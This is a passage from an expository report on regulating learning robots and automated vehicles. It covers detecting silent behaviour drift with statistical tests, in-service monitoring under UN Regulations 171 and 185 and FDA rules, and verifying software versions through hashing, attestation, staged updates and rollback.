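Some learning systems have a fallback that resembles runtime assurance but protects much less. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the arm returned to its original model when it rejected a correction. But a learned model made this choice based on which action seemed more likely to succeed, rather than which was safe, and the original model was also a large neural network that nobody had verified. *ENPIRE*'s fixed movement limits are closer to a real safeguard because the coding agents could not change them and crossing them ended the attempt.

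An authority that relied on runtime assurance would need to approve the monitor, the backup controller and the assumptions about brakes and people. It would also need proof that the learner could not alter any of them. The EU's Machinery Regulation already encourages this design through its checks on self-evolving safety systems. But certifying the safeguard would cover only the accidents the safeguard was designed to prevent. The maker would still need to test for other errors, such as giving someone the wrong medicine.

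## Silent behaviour drift

Silent behaviour drift is an unannounced and often unnoticed change in how a machine behaves. For example, a delivery robot with worn brakes needs more room to stop, even though neither its maker nor the robot itself has changed any software. Such drift usually produces no new version for an authority to approve, so regulators have to rely on someone measuring how machines perform in use.

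### What causes drift

A machine's inputs can change, which statisticians call data drift. Suppose a warehouse arm was trained to pick up cardboard boxes, and its owner switches to shiny plastic pouches. The camera images no longer resemble the training data, so the arm drops more items.

In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right response to them changes. If a supplier starts making its boxes from thinner card, they look the same to a robot's camera, but the grip that used to hold them now crushes them.

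Wear and miscalibration change the robot's body. If a knock turns a delivery robot's camera by two degrees, the robot misplaces a pedestrian five metres away by about 17 centimetres. The control model receives changed inputs here too, but the robot needs repair, not retraining.

Drift can also be a side effect of a change made for another reason. Engineers might compress camera images more heavily to cut data costs, and so blur distant pedestrians. An owner might alter a setting, or a cloud company might replace a model that the robot depends on. Even the company that makes a change may not notice its effect on behaviour at first. Waymo took weeks to find out that its August 2025 software release had changed how its cars treated school buses.

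### How to detect it

One method is to compare the inputs a machine receives now with those it received when its maker tested it. The maker might record how bright the images are or how many people appear in them. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 10% of the test images were darker than some level and 35% of this week's are, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. This comparison works even if nobody knows whether the robot did its job. However, it reacts to harmless changes, such as a repainted wall, and would miss the thinner card.

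Tracking outcomes is more direct. The maker counts failed tasks, near misses or takeovers by remote staff. But a failure is counted only if someone recognises it, and a robot arm that crushes the contents of a box may record a success. The counts also depend on where the machines work. A delivery fleet that expands from the suburbs into a city centre will have more near misses per kilometre even if it drives no worse. *In use monitoring of AVs*, a report by the British transport research company TRL, recommends adjusting for such differences in exposure to risk. It also notes that early automated vehicles cover far fewer miles than conventional ones, which makes their event rates hard to compare.

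A maker can also replay a fixed set of tests on the current software. This is a good way to catch a change in a remote model, because the same image should produce the same answer as last month, apart from some random variation. But old recordings cannot reveal that a camera has since been bent or that packaging has changed. They are also weak evidence about driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that recorded images can support a comparison of perception, but a claim about driving also needs evidence of how commands, movement and later observations affect one another.

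The robot can repeat some tests physically. At its charging station, for example, it could look at a printed target at a known distance or lift a known weight.

| Cause of drift | Comparing inputs | Tracking outcomes | Replaying recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic pouches replace boxes | Likely to detect it | Detects it if someone records the drops | Misses it |
| Boxes made of thinner card | Misses it | Detects it if someone records the damage | Misses it |
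| Camera knocked out of line | May detect it | Detects it if errors become frequent | Misses it |
| Cloud company replaces a model | Usually misses it | Detects it if performance falls | Likely to detect it |

### A cumulative-sum test

Failures vary by chance, so a maker needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess over many days. If x is the number of failures on day t, the running total is

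Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and the test raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h. The allowance k lies between the normal number of failures and the number that would cause concern. For independent failures that normally average a per day and might rise to b, the best choice is

k = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

Suppose a fleet does 20,000 tasks a day and drift would double its failure rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 tasks. Expected failures would rise from 20 to 40 a day, so k is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, and h is set at 10. If the fleet has 22 failures on Monday and 17 on Tuesday, both below k, the total stays at zero. If drift then begins and the fleet has 36 failures on Wednesday and 41 on Thursday, the total rises to 7.1 and then to 19.2, which is above h and sets off the alarm.

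On average, this test would detect the doubling in about a day and a half, with a 58% chance of an alarm on the first day and more than 90% by the end of the second. False alarms would be at least 1,024 (2¹⁰) days apart on average, because each extra unit of h doubles the guaranteed minimum.

A single robot that does 40 tasks a day produces far less evidence. Over 250 days, it would fail 10 times on average at the normal rate and 20 times at the doubled rate. An engineer who treated 15 or more failures as a sign of a fault would still wrongly suspect 8% of healthy robots and miss 10% of faulty ones.

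| | Whole fleet | 50 robots | One robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Expected failures per day, before and after | 20 and 40 | 2 and 4 | 0.04 and 0.08 |
| Alarm level, h | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Average time to detect the doubling | 1.5 days | About a week | About 4.5 months |
| Average time between false alarms | Over 1,000 days | About 500 days | About 1,300 days |

The fleet's total would not reveal one faulty robot, which would raise expected failures only from 20 to 20.04 a day. Testing all 500 robots separately at the level in the last column would give the maker a false alarm every two or three days. A better approach is to group robots whose failures might share a cause, such as those with the same batch of cameras or the same cleaning contractor.

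Real failures may cluster on rainy days or before Christmas, which would cause more false alarms than these calculations predict. Small changes take longer to detect. With a test designed for a 10% rise, from 20 failures a day to 22, the fleet would need about five weeks.

### What clinical studies have found

The best field evidence of drift comes from hospitals, which keep records of what happened to each patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) covers a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After the first COVID-19 patients arrived, the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because many of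 the new patients were very ill and the researchers counted alerts without checking each one.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Otles and colleagues, also 2021) shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. It followed a model at the University of Michigan that predicts which patients will catch a bowel infection in hospital. In a test on the previous year's records, the model ranked an infected patient above an uninfected one 77.8% of the time. In live use this fell to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The error in its predicted probabilities, measured by the Brier score, grew more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. The researchers attributed most of the gap to differences in how the hospital's live computer system and the research database supplied data, rather than to a change in the patients.

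Whether monitoring detects drift also depends on what is measured. In a 2017 paper on calibration drift, Davis and colleagues built seven models of kidney injury from US veterans' hospital records and tested them on nine later years of data. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, which a monitor that checked only the ranking would have missed. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, Kore and colleagues found that the arrival of COVID-19 clearly changed the images, but the model's overall accuracy barely moved.

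### What robot and driving studies have found

Robot researchers have mostly studied drift by changing conditions on purpose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) altered seven aspects of simulated tasks for robot arms, including lighting, camera position and the arm's starting posture. Modest changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%, and changes to camera position and starting posture were among the most damaging. Rewording the instructions had little effect, apparently because the models often ignored them. Together with the *LIBERO-MAX* tests that changed a scene halfway through a task, these results show that a knocked camera could greatly impair a robot's performance, but they don't measure how often this happens.

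Remote models can change considerably between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4, both long since replaced. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A robot that relied on a similar service could change just as abruptly, and its owner probably wouldn't suspect the cloud company.

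Driving data is less useful for detecting behaviour drift than its quantity suggests. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but they pooled the miles from successive software versions. A good average over several years could include a few bad months. NHTSA also lets companies keep the software version in a crash report confidential, so outsiders often cannot compare versions themselves.

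Measuring near misses would help, but researchers seldom do it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of work on how simulated tests differ from real driving, found 107 studies that compared sensor data or perception. Only 34 measured a safety outcome, usually collisions, and three of those used safety distance or near misses.

No published study seems to have followed robots for months after sale and measured how much their behaviour drifted. Makers may have this information in their maintenance and remote-support records, but they have little reason to publish it.

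### Monitoring driver assistance under Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires makers to measure and report how their systems perform once in use (in-service monitoring). According to UNECE's text, the monitoring programme must provide evidence of the system's safety in service "to the extent feasible".

The maker must report a "safety-critical occurrence" soonest. This is a collision with the system switched on in which someone needs medical assistance or an airbag or similar protective device goes off. The maker must notify the approval authority as soon as practical after learning of one, even if the system was on only at some point in the five seconds before the collision. It must then investigate whether the system was involved. If the system was a likely cause, the maker tells the authority what it will do about the design, and the authority informs its counterparts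 in other countries when a remedy is necessary.

At least once a year, the maker must also report:

- the safety-critical occurrences it knows about
- how many vehicles have the system and how far they have driven with it active or on standby
- how often the system responded to an unavailable driver
- how often it switched itself or a feature off, and whether the reason was a detected failure, a situation beyond its limits or something else
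- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system had determined.

The figures on switching off could reveal some kinds of wear. For example, detected failures might rise if cameras fogged up as cars aged. The regulation's definition of the system's detection range also accounts for sensors deteriorating over the vehicle's life.

But if the system gradually starts braking later and drivers press the brake themselves to avoid a crash, the figures in the list might not change. Driver overrides may be the best early sign of drift in a system with a human driver. The regulation defines them but does not require makers to report them, and an authority can ask for them only by agreement with the maker.

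When a system changes significantly during the year, the report must give separate results for each stage, which helps an authority link a decline to an update. But if the maker considered an update insignificant, a side effect of that update would not be visible in the annual total.

GRVA adopted amendments in September 2026 that align Regulation 171's provisions on continued compliance with those for automated lane keeping, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments may lead authorities to check makers' processes more regularly, which is different from measuring the cars themselves.

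### Monitoring automated driving under Regulation 185

Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, gives monitoring a larger role because no driver is there to correct the car. According to Sidley, the draft parallel text for countries such as the United States requires makers to monitor how their systems operate, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. Cars must also store safety-related data throughout their working lives, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

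The reportable occurrences include "performance issues constituting an unreasonable risk to safety". This category could cover drift before it causes a crash, so its interpretation matters more here than the definition of a collision.

In 2026 experts proposed several changes to how the guidance explains which degradations count. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) suggested that a degradation should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would cover degradations that affect the car's ability to drive in its declared conditions and are "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation". It would also delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding thresholds for overall exposure to hazards.

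Narrowing the category makes sense because authorities would receive thousands of trivial reports if makers had to report every fluctuation. But late braking reduces the safety margin before it causes a crash. Without references to reduced safety margins, a maker could more easily decide that a doubling of near misses was still acceptable, and the authority might never hear of it.

Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would state that makers analyse all occurrences after deployment but need not find something to correct each time. That is sensible for isolated events, but an authority would still need to check whether the maker had looked for patterns across occurrences.

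In October 2026 the UK listed drafting problems that the UN group should fix. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they include a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and uncertainty about how the thresholds for reporting single events interact with the categories for systemic ones. The second problem matters for drift, because each event may be too minor to report even when there are far too many of them.

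### The European Commission's safety indicators

Safety performance indicators measure whether a system is still as safe as its maker claimed. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes attaching them to individual claims in a safety case. For example, if a maker claims that its robot detects pedestrians at least three metres away, the indicator could be the share of pedestrians it first detects at a shorter distance. A rise in that share would show that the claim was failing, even if the robot had not hit anyone.

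The European Commission's October 2026 paper on safety indicators separates lagging indicators, which record outcomes such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, which record precursors such as near misses and risky behaviour. The paper's data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes came from SHRP2, a US study that recorded thousands of ordinary drivers in the early 2010s.

The paper's 88% result for the distance to the vehicle ahead corresponds to an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, the AUC was 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

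These are good results, but a single warning would still be weak evidence of a coming crash. Suppose the distances before crashes and those in normal driving follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.883, a threshold could then flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, there would be about 25,000 false warnings for every crash flagged.

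The same indicator works much better for a whole fleet. If a maker samples 10,000 stretches of driving each week and normally flags 20% of them, that figure would rarely vary by more than 0.8 percentage points by chance. The maker could detect a rise to 22% within a week, long before the fleet had enough crashes to compare crash rates.

The main weakness is that the data came from people. An automated car may follow other vehicles closely because it reacts faster, or keep its distance and still misjudge a cyclist. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to field data. Makers could also learn to improve their scores on the indicator without improving safety, for example by having cars leave so much room on a motorway that other drivers keep cutting in.

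In a separate paper that month, the Commission proposed amendments to Regulation 185 that would add leading indicators, define reportable occurrences by measurable criteria, and explicitly link monitoring results to corrective action and review of the approval. The last change may matter most, because an authority that receives worrying results needs to know what it can do about them.

### FDA monitoring rules

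The FDA requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Failing to meet a performance specification counts as a malfunction, so in principle a maker that discovered a dangerous fall in accuracy might have to report it.

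In practice, the rule applies to events one at a time. If diagnostic software goes from finding 90% of tumours to finding 85%, each additional missed tumour looks like an expected error. A doctor who discovers one of them months later cannot tell that it is part of a trend.

The FDA can order makers of certain higher-risk devices to carry out surveillance after sale, and can make studies a condition of premarket approval. Predetermined change control plans may also include monitoring. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe how they plan to monitor performance when they apply. None of this creates a general duty to measure whether an AI device stays accurate in use.

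On 30 September 2025, the FDA published a request for public comment on measuring and evaluating AI-enabled devices in the real world. The agency asked about performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, the results that should trigger a response, and how people's use of a device affects it. It wanted to hear about methods already working in practice, and accepted comments until 1 December 2025. It said the request did not set out new regulatory expectations.

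The request covers the right problems. Its questions about triggers are especially useful because hospitals and makers can collect data for years without agreeing on when to act. Many of the answers would also apply to robots, but robot makers usually have no later test, like a biopsy in medicine, to confirm whether a movement was correct.

### Drift without a reportable event

Suppose near misses in a fleet of cars rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 trips, and nobody gets hurt. Under Regulation 171, the maker would probably have nothing to report. Under Regulation 185, it might have to report a performance issue if it noticed the increase and judged the risk to be unreasonable. The FDA would learn of a similar decline in a device it regulates only if someone identified a malfunction or the maker had agreed to monitor the measure that declined.

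All three sets of rules leave the most important judgement to the maker. A responsible company may well find the problem, since it has the data and can easily run a cumulative-sum test. But the duty to report begins only after the company has recognised the problem, so a company that measures less has less to report. A school district was counting violations by Waymo's vehicles, which is partly how it came to light that they were continuing and why NHTSA queried the company's school bus remedy, but outsiders seldom count near misses with pedestrians.

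An authority could close much of this gap when it first approves a machine, by agreeing with the maker on a few indicators, the group of machines each one covers and the level at which each triggers an alarm. The maker would then have to notify the authority of every alarm, whether or not it thought the cause was serious. The number of indicators has to stay small. If a maker ran 50 independent tests every week and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one false alarm in about 40% of weeks, and people would soon start to ignore the alarms.

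Such a duty would work well for a fleet-wide fault in cars or delivery robots that record their near misses. It would help much less with one home robot whose wrist sensor is wearing out, because months could pass before the fault was detectable in the data. A yearly inspection or a self-test at the charging station would probably find it sooner.

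## Checking which software a machine is running

When a fleet's near misses double or a robot hits someone, an investigator will want to know which software was running at the time. If the maker's records are wrong, or someone has altered the robot, the investigator could spend weeks testing the wrong version.

Suppose a maker sends an update, version 8.2, to 10,000 delivery robots. It contains new program code and a retrained control model.

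### From build server to robot

The build server packs the code and the model's weights into one file and computes its hash, a number based on the file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same hash.

If the file on a robot has the same hash as the file on the build server, the two are identical, but they may still be unsafe. For example, if a retrained model had got worse at detecting wheelchair users, every robot would have the same fault and every hash would match.

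The maker then signs the hash with a private key. Each robot holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that anyone tested the file or that the build server was free of tampering. In 2019, attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. In spring 2020, the company began signing updates that contained the attackers' code and sending them to thousands of customers.

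Secure start-up checks the software each time the robot is switched on. A small program fixed in the robot's chip checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, until the control software is running. If a signature is wrong, the robot does not start. But an attacker who exploits a bug in a running program can change what it does without changing the files, and a robot may go for weeks without restarting. Some designs check programs but not the data files they load, which may include the model's weights.

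With remote attestation, a machine gives a distant computer cryptographic proof of its software state. During start-up, the robot computes the hash of each program before running it and passes the hash, h, to a security chip. The chip combines h with the value already in a register, R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on what the robot loaded and in what order. The investigator's computer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with R, using a key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, a robot that has been tampered with cannot reuse an old reply.

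If R matches the value for version 8.2, the robot loaded version 8.2 when it last started, assuming the chip is sound. The reply may not reveal tampering after startup, and it covers only the current session. To find out what the robot was running at 14:32 last Tuesday, an investigator needs a reply from shortly before then, stored where neither the robot nor its maker could alter it. A robot that sent a reply every hour and after every restart would provide such a record.

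### Settings, memory and cloud models

Checking a robot's programs would not reveal that an owner had raised its top speed in the settings, or that the robot had saved a faulty map that could lead it down a flight of steps. The maker could hash the settings and compare them with permitted values. Hashing the robot's memory, including its maps, is less useful because memory changes constantly and has no approved value to compare it with. The hash can show only that a saved copy is genuine.

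Attestation by the robot also doesn't cover a model running on someone else's server. When Boston Dynamics moved Spot's image service to Gemini, the files on the robots could have stayed the same. Anyone investigating a wrong gauge reading would need a log of which cloud model produced it. The cloud company would also have to keep the old model usable so that it could be tested again.

### When the machine learns

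A machine that learns on board can change its behaviour without changing its version number. The drone that adapted to a 350 g load did so by adjusting 100 numbers in its model. If a drone stores those numbers in a separate file, the hash of the main model still matches the maker's register, so checking it doesn't reveal the change. If it stores them in the main model, each drone soon has a different hash, and none matches the register.

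A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a known time, can restore part of the link. The 100 numbers take up 400 bytes at four bytes each, so saving them every five seconds would need about 7 MB a day. A complete model with three billion parameters takes up about 6 GB at two bytes per parameter, so saving it every night would need 2.2 TB a year. A maker could save only the parameters that changed, or keep a week of copies and preserve them after an accident.

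A change log could record when each change happened, what prompted it and the hash of the resulting software. If each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry means the hash in the next one no longer matches. Someone outside the company should hold a recent hash, or the company could rewrite the whole log without detection.

An investigator who has the last checkpoint from before an accident can run the model on the recorded camera images. Its output may differ slightly from the original because parallel processors can round numbers differently. If nobody kept the images, or the robot was also using a saved skill, the checkpoint explains only part of what happened.

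### What UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 require

UNECE Regulation 156 requires the maker to take reasonable measures to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and the process that delivers them. For each version of approved software, the maker must keep "integrity validation data", which may include checksums and hashes. It must also be able to verify that the software on a component matches its RXSWIN, the identifier that links software to an approval. The regulation does not specifically require signatures, secure start-up or remote attestation.

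The maker must protect the RXSWIN, or the version numbers it uses instead, against unauthorised changes, but such a number is weaker evidence than a hash. If someone replaced the steering software without changing the number, the car's diagnostic port would still show the approved version.

The authority must periodically check the maker's processes and decisions, particularly decisions not to notify it of an update, and may do so by sampling. An examiner could pick a few cars and compare hashes of their software with the maker's register. This would catch unrecorded changes, but not a recorded update that the maker had wrongly judged minor.

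Before a wireless update, the maker must be able to tell the user how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the maker must tell the user whether the update succeeded and what changed. In the UK, when an update adds automated lane keeping to a car that is already registered, the maker must also explain how it will get the owner's consent and tell the owner to inform their insurer, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

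If a wireless update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It can start installing only if it has enough power to finish and to restore the previous version if needed.

The Vehicle Certification Agency calls ISO 24089 the closest standard to Regulation 156, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2025 proposal to map the regulation's requirements to the standard. The standard's final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), does not prescribe specific technologies. It covers the company's processes and servers, the vehicle, the update package and the update "campaign". In a campaign, the company selects vehicles, sends them the update, and monitors and documents whether each one received, installed and activated it. These results do not cover how well the vehicle drove afterwards.

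ISO's draft defines vehicle configuration information as a full account of hardware versions, software versions and configuration parameters. Its definition of software includes data that may change while a program runs, which seems to cover a model that learns on the vehicle. But the standard deals with packages that an organisation assembles and deploys, so most of its requirements probably do not apply to learning that changes the software without such a package.

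### What data recorders keep

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry must include the reason, the date and a time accurate to within a second. An investigator must also be able to identify the lane keeping software present at the time.

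The maker can meet this requirement with the RXSWIN alone. Several software versions may share the same RXSWIN, so the investigator may still have to ask the maker which version the car had. Regulation 156 requires a list of the vehicles an update was meant for, but does not expressly require the date each vehicle installed it.

The recorder must protect its data against tampering, and for cars the data must survive a serious crash. When its memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the text mentions a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use.

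Ordinary crash recorders typically record only crashes severe enough to set off airbags, and may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist (Chen and Hynd, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, 2025). Recorders for automated driving should capture more. A proposed correction to the draft of Regulation 185, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. As of February 2026, the drafting group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026).

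A recording is useful only if investigators can get it. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. Within minutes, the Tesla sent a recording of the crash to the company's servers and then deleted its own copy. When police and her family's lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 a specialist working for the family found evidence of the upload in the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden the data on purpose.

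In that case the police lacked a recording, but investigators depend on the maker in the same way when they need it to identify a software version. If the police had been able to read the car's upload log themselves, they would have known in 2019 that the recording existed.

### Releasing an update in stages

Version records also let a maker compare robots that have an update with robots that do not. Suppose each of the 10,000 delivery robots makes 20 deliveries a day, and under the old version a robot bumps into something once in every 2,000 deliveries. The maker releases version 8.2 in three stages and watches each for five days:

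| Share of fleet | Deliveries in five days | Bumps expected if nothing has changed | Stop at | Increase this would catch 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 robots) | 10,000 | 5 | 10 bumps | Three times as many |
| 10% (1,000 robots) | 100,000 | 50 | 63 bumps | 50% more |
| All 10,000 robots | 1,000,000 | 500 | 540 bumps | 15% more |

If version 8.2 is no worse than the old one, each rule still has a 3% to 4% chance of stopping it. If it triples the rate of bumps, releasing it to the whole fleet would cause about 1,000 extra bumps in five days, while the first stage would cause about ten.

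Rare faults are likely to go undetected in the first two stages. If version 8.2 injures someone once in every two million deliveries, there is only about a 5% chance of an injury during those stages. Once every robot has the update, someone will be injured about every ten days. The maker should also stop the release after any serious injury, without waiting for the bump count.

The maker should set these limits before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse bumps that exceed them. The first 100 robots should work in a mix of districts and weather. The maker should also compare them with robots running the old version in the same places on the same days, so that it can tell the effects of the update from the effects of events such as a snowstorm. The first two stages take ten days, so a maker that retrains its model weekly would have a newer version ready before this one reached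 the whole fleet. Regulation 156 does not require staged release.

### When rollback is unsafe or impossible

If a stage goes badly, the maker can roll back to the earlier version. Many machines keep the old software in a second storage area, so they can switch back by restarting. Regulation 156 requires that a vehicle can recover from a failed installation, but it does not require a way to undo an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly.

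A rollback should not make a robot restart halfway across a road or while carrying someone. It may also bring back a fault in the old version. If Waymo had rolled back its November 2025 release, its cars would have regained the school bus fault. Attackers could try to reinstall an old version that has a security hole, because its signature is still valid. Many devices prevent this with a counter that blocks older versions, but the counter can block a rollback that the maker wants.

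Sometimes the old version no longer works. It may not support a replacement camera, or it may be unable to read maps that the new version has converted. A cloud company may have shut down the model that the old version relied on. If the machine learns, restoring an old checkpoint could also remove a useful adaptation, such as a drone's adjustment to a damaged rotor. In these cases the maker may have to restrict or stop the machines until it has a corrected version.

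### Objections to inspection

Recording and proving software versions costs money, though any company that releases updates in stages already needs to know which robots have which version. A security chip costs only a few dollars, and 10,000 robots each sending a 2 KB attestation reply every hour would total less than 500 MB a day. Keeping every old version and the hardware to run it is more expensive, especially for a small company. A regulator could require this only for machines that can seriously hurt people, and let makers discard versions after a set period.

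Makers also worry about trade secrets, since a control model may be the most valuable thing a robot company owns. A hash reveals almost nothing about the model, so the maker could file the hash with an authority on the day of release and keep the model private. After an accident, the maker would have to produce a file with the same hash, which would prevent it from substituting a safer version. Investigators would still have to run the model, perhaps on the maker's premises. Regulation 156 already requires makers to give authorities enough information for its checks, even when that information is secret, and requires authorities to keep it confidential.

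Privacy is a stronger objection to recordings than to version logs. A log showing that a home robot ran version 8.2 on Tuesday reveals little, but 14 seconds of video may show a family in their kitchen. A recorder can overwrite its images unless an event triggers it to keep them. For automated lane keeping, national law can require that dates and times be removed when someone retrieves the data along with crash data. Under UNECE's text, the time between each event and the crash then replaces them. This protects the driver's privacy but makes the data harder to match with a log on the maker's server.

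Secure start-up can also prevent owners from repairing their machines. If a robot runs only software signed by its maker, the owner cannot fix a fault after the maker closes, and an independent workshop may be unable to fit a new sensor. Makers reply that open access helps attackers. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law giving car owners and independent garages access to data that cars send wirelessly. NHTSA told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply, because someone could use that access to take control of cars remotely. Two months later it accepted a compromise in which garages would connect over a short-range wireless link.

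Attestation allows a similar compromise because it can identify altered software without blocking it. A farmer could install new software on an old field robot, and the attestation record would show that the maker was not responsible for that software. The maker might then use the record to refuse parts or service, so the law would have to limit how companies use it. For functions that protect other people, such as emergency braking, a regulator could still require approved software but let independent workshops apply for signing keys.
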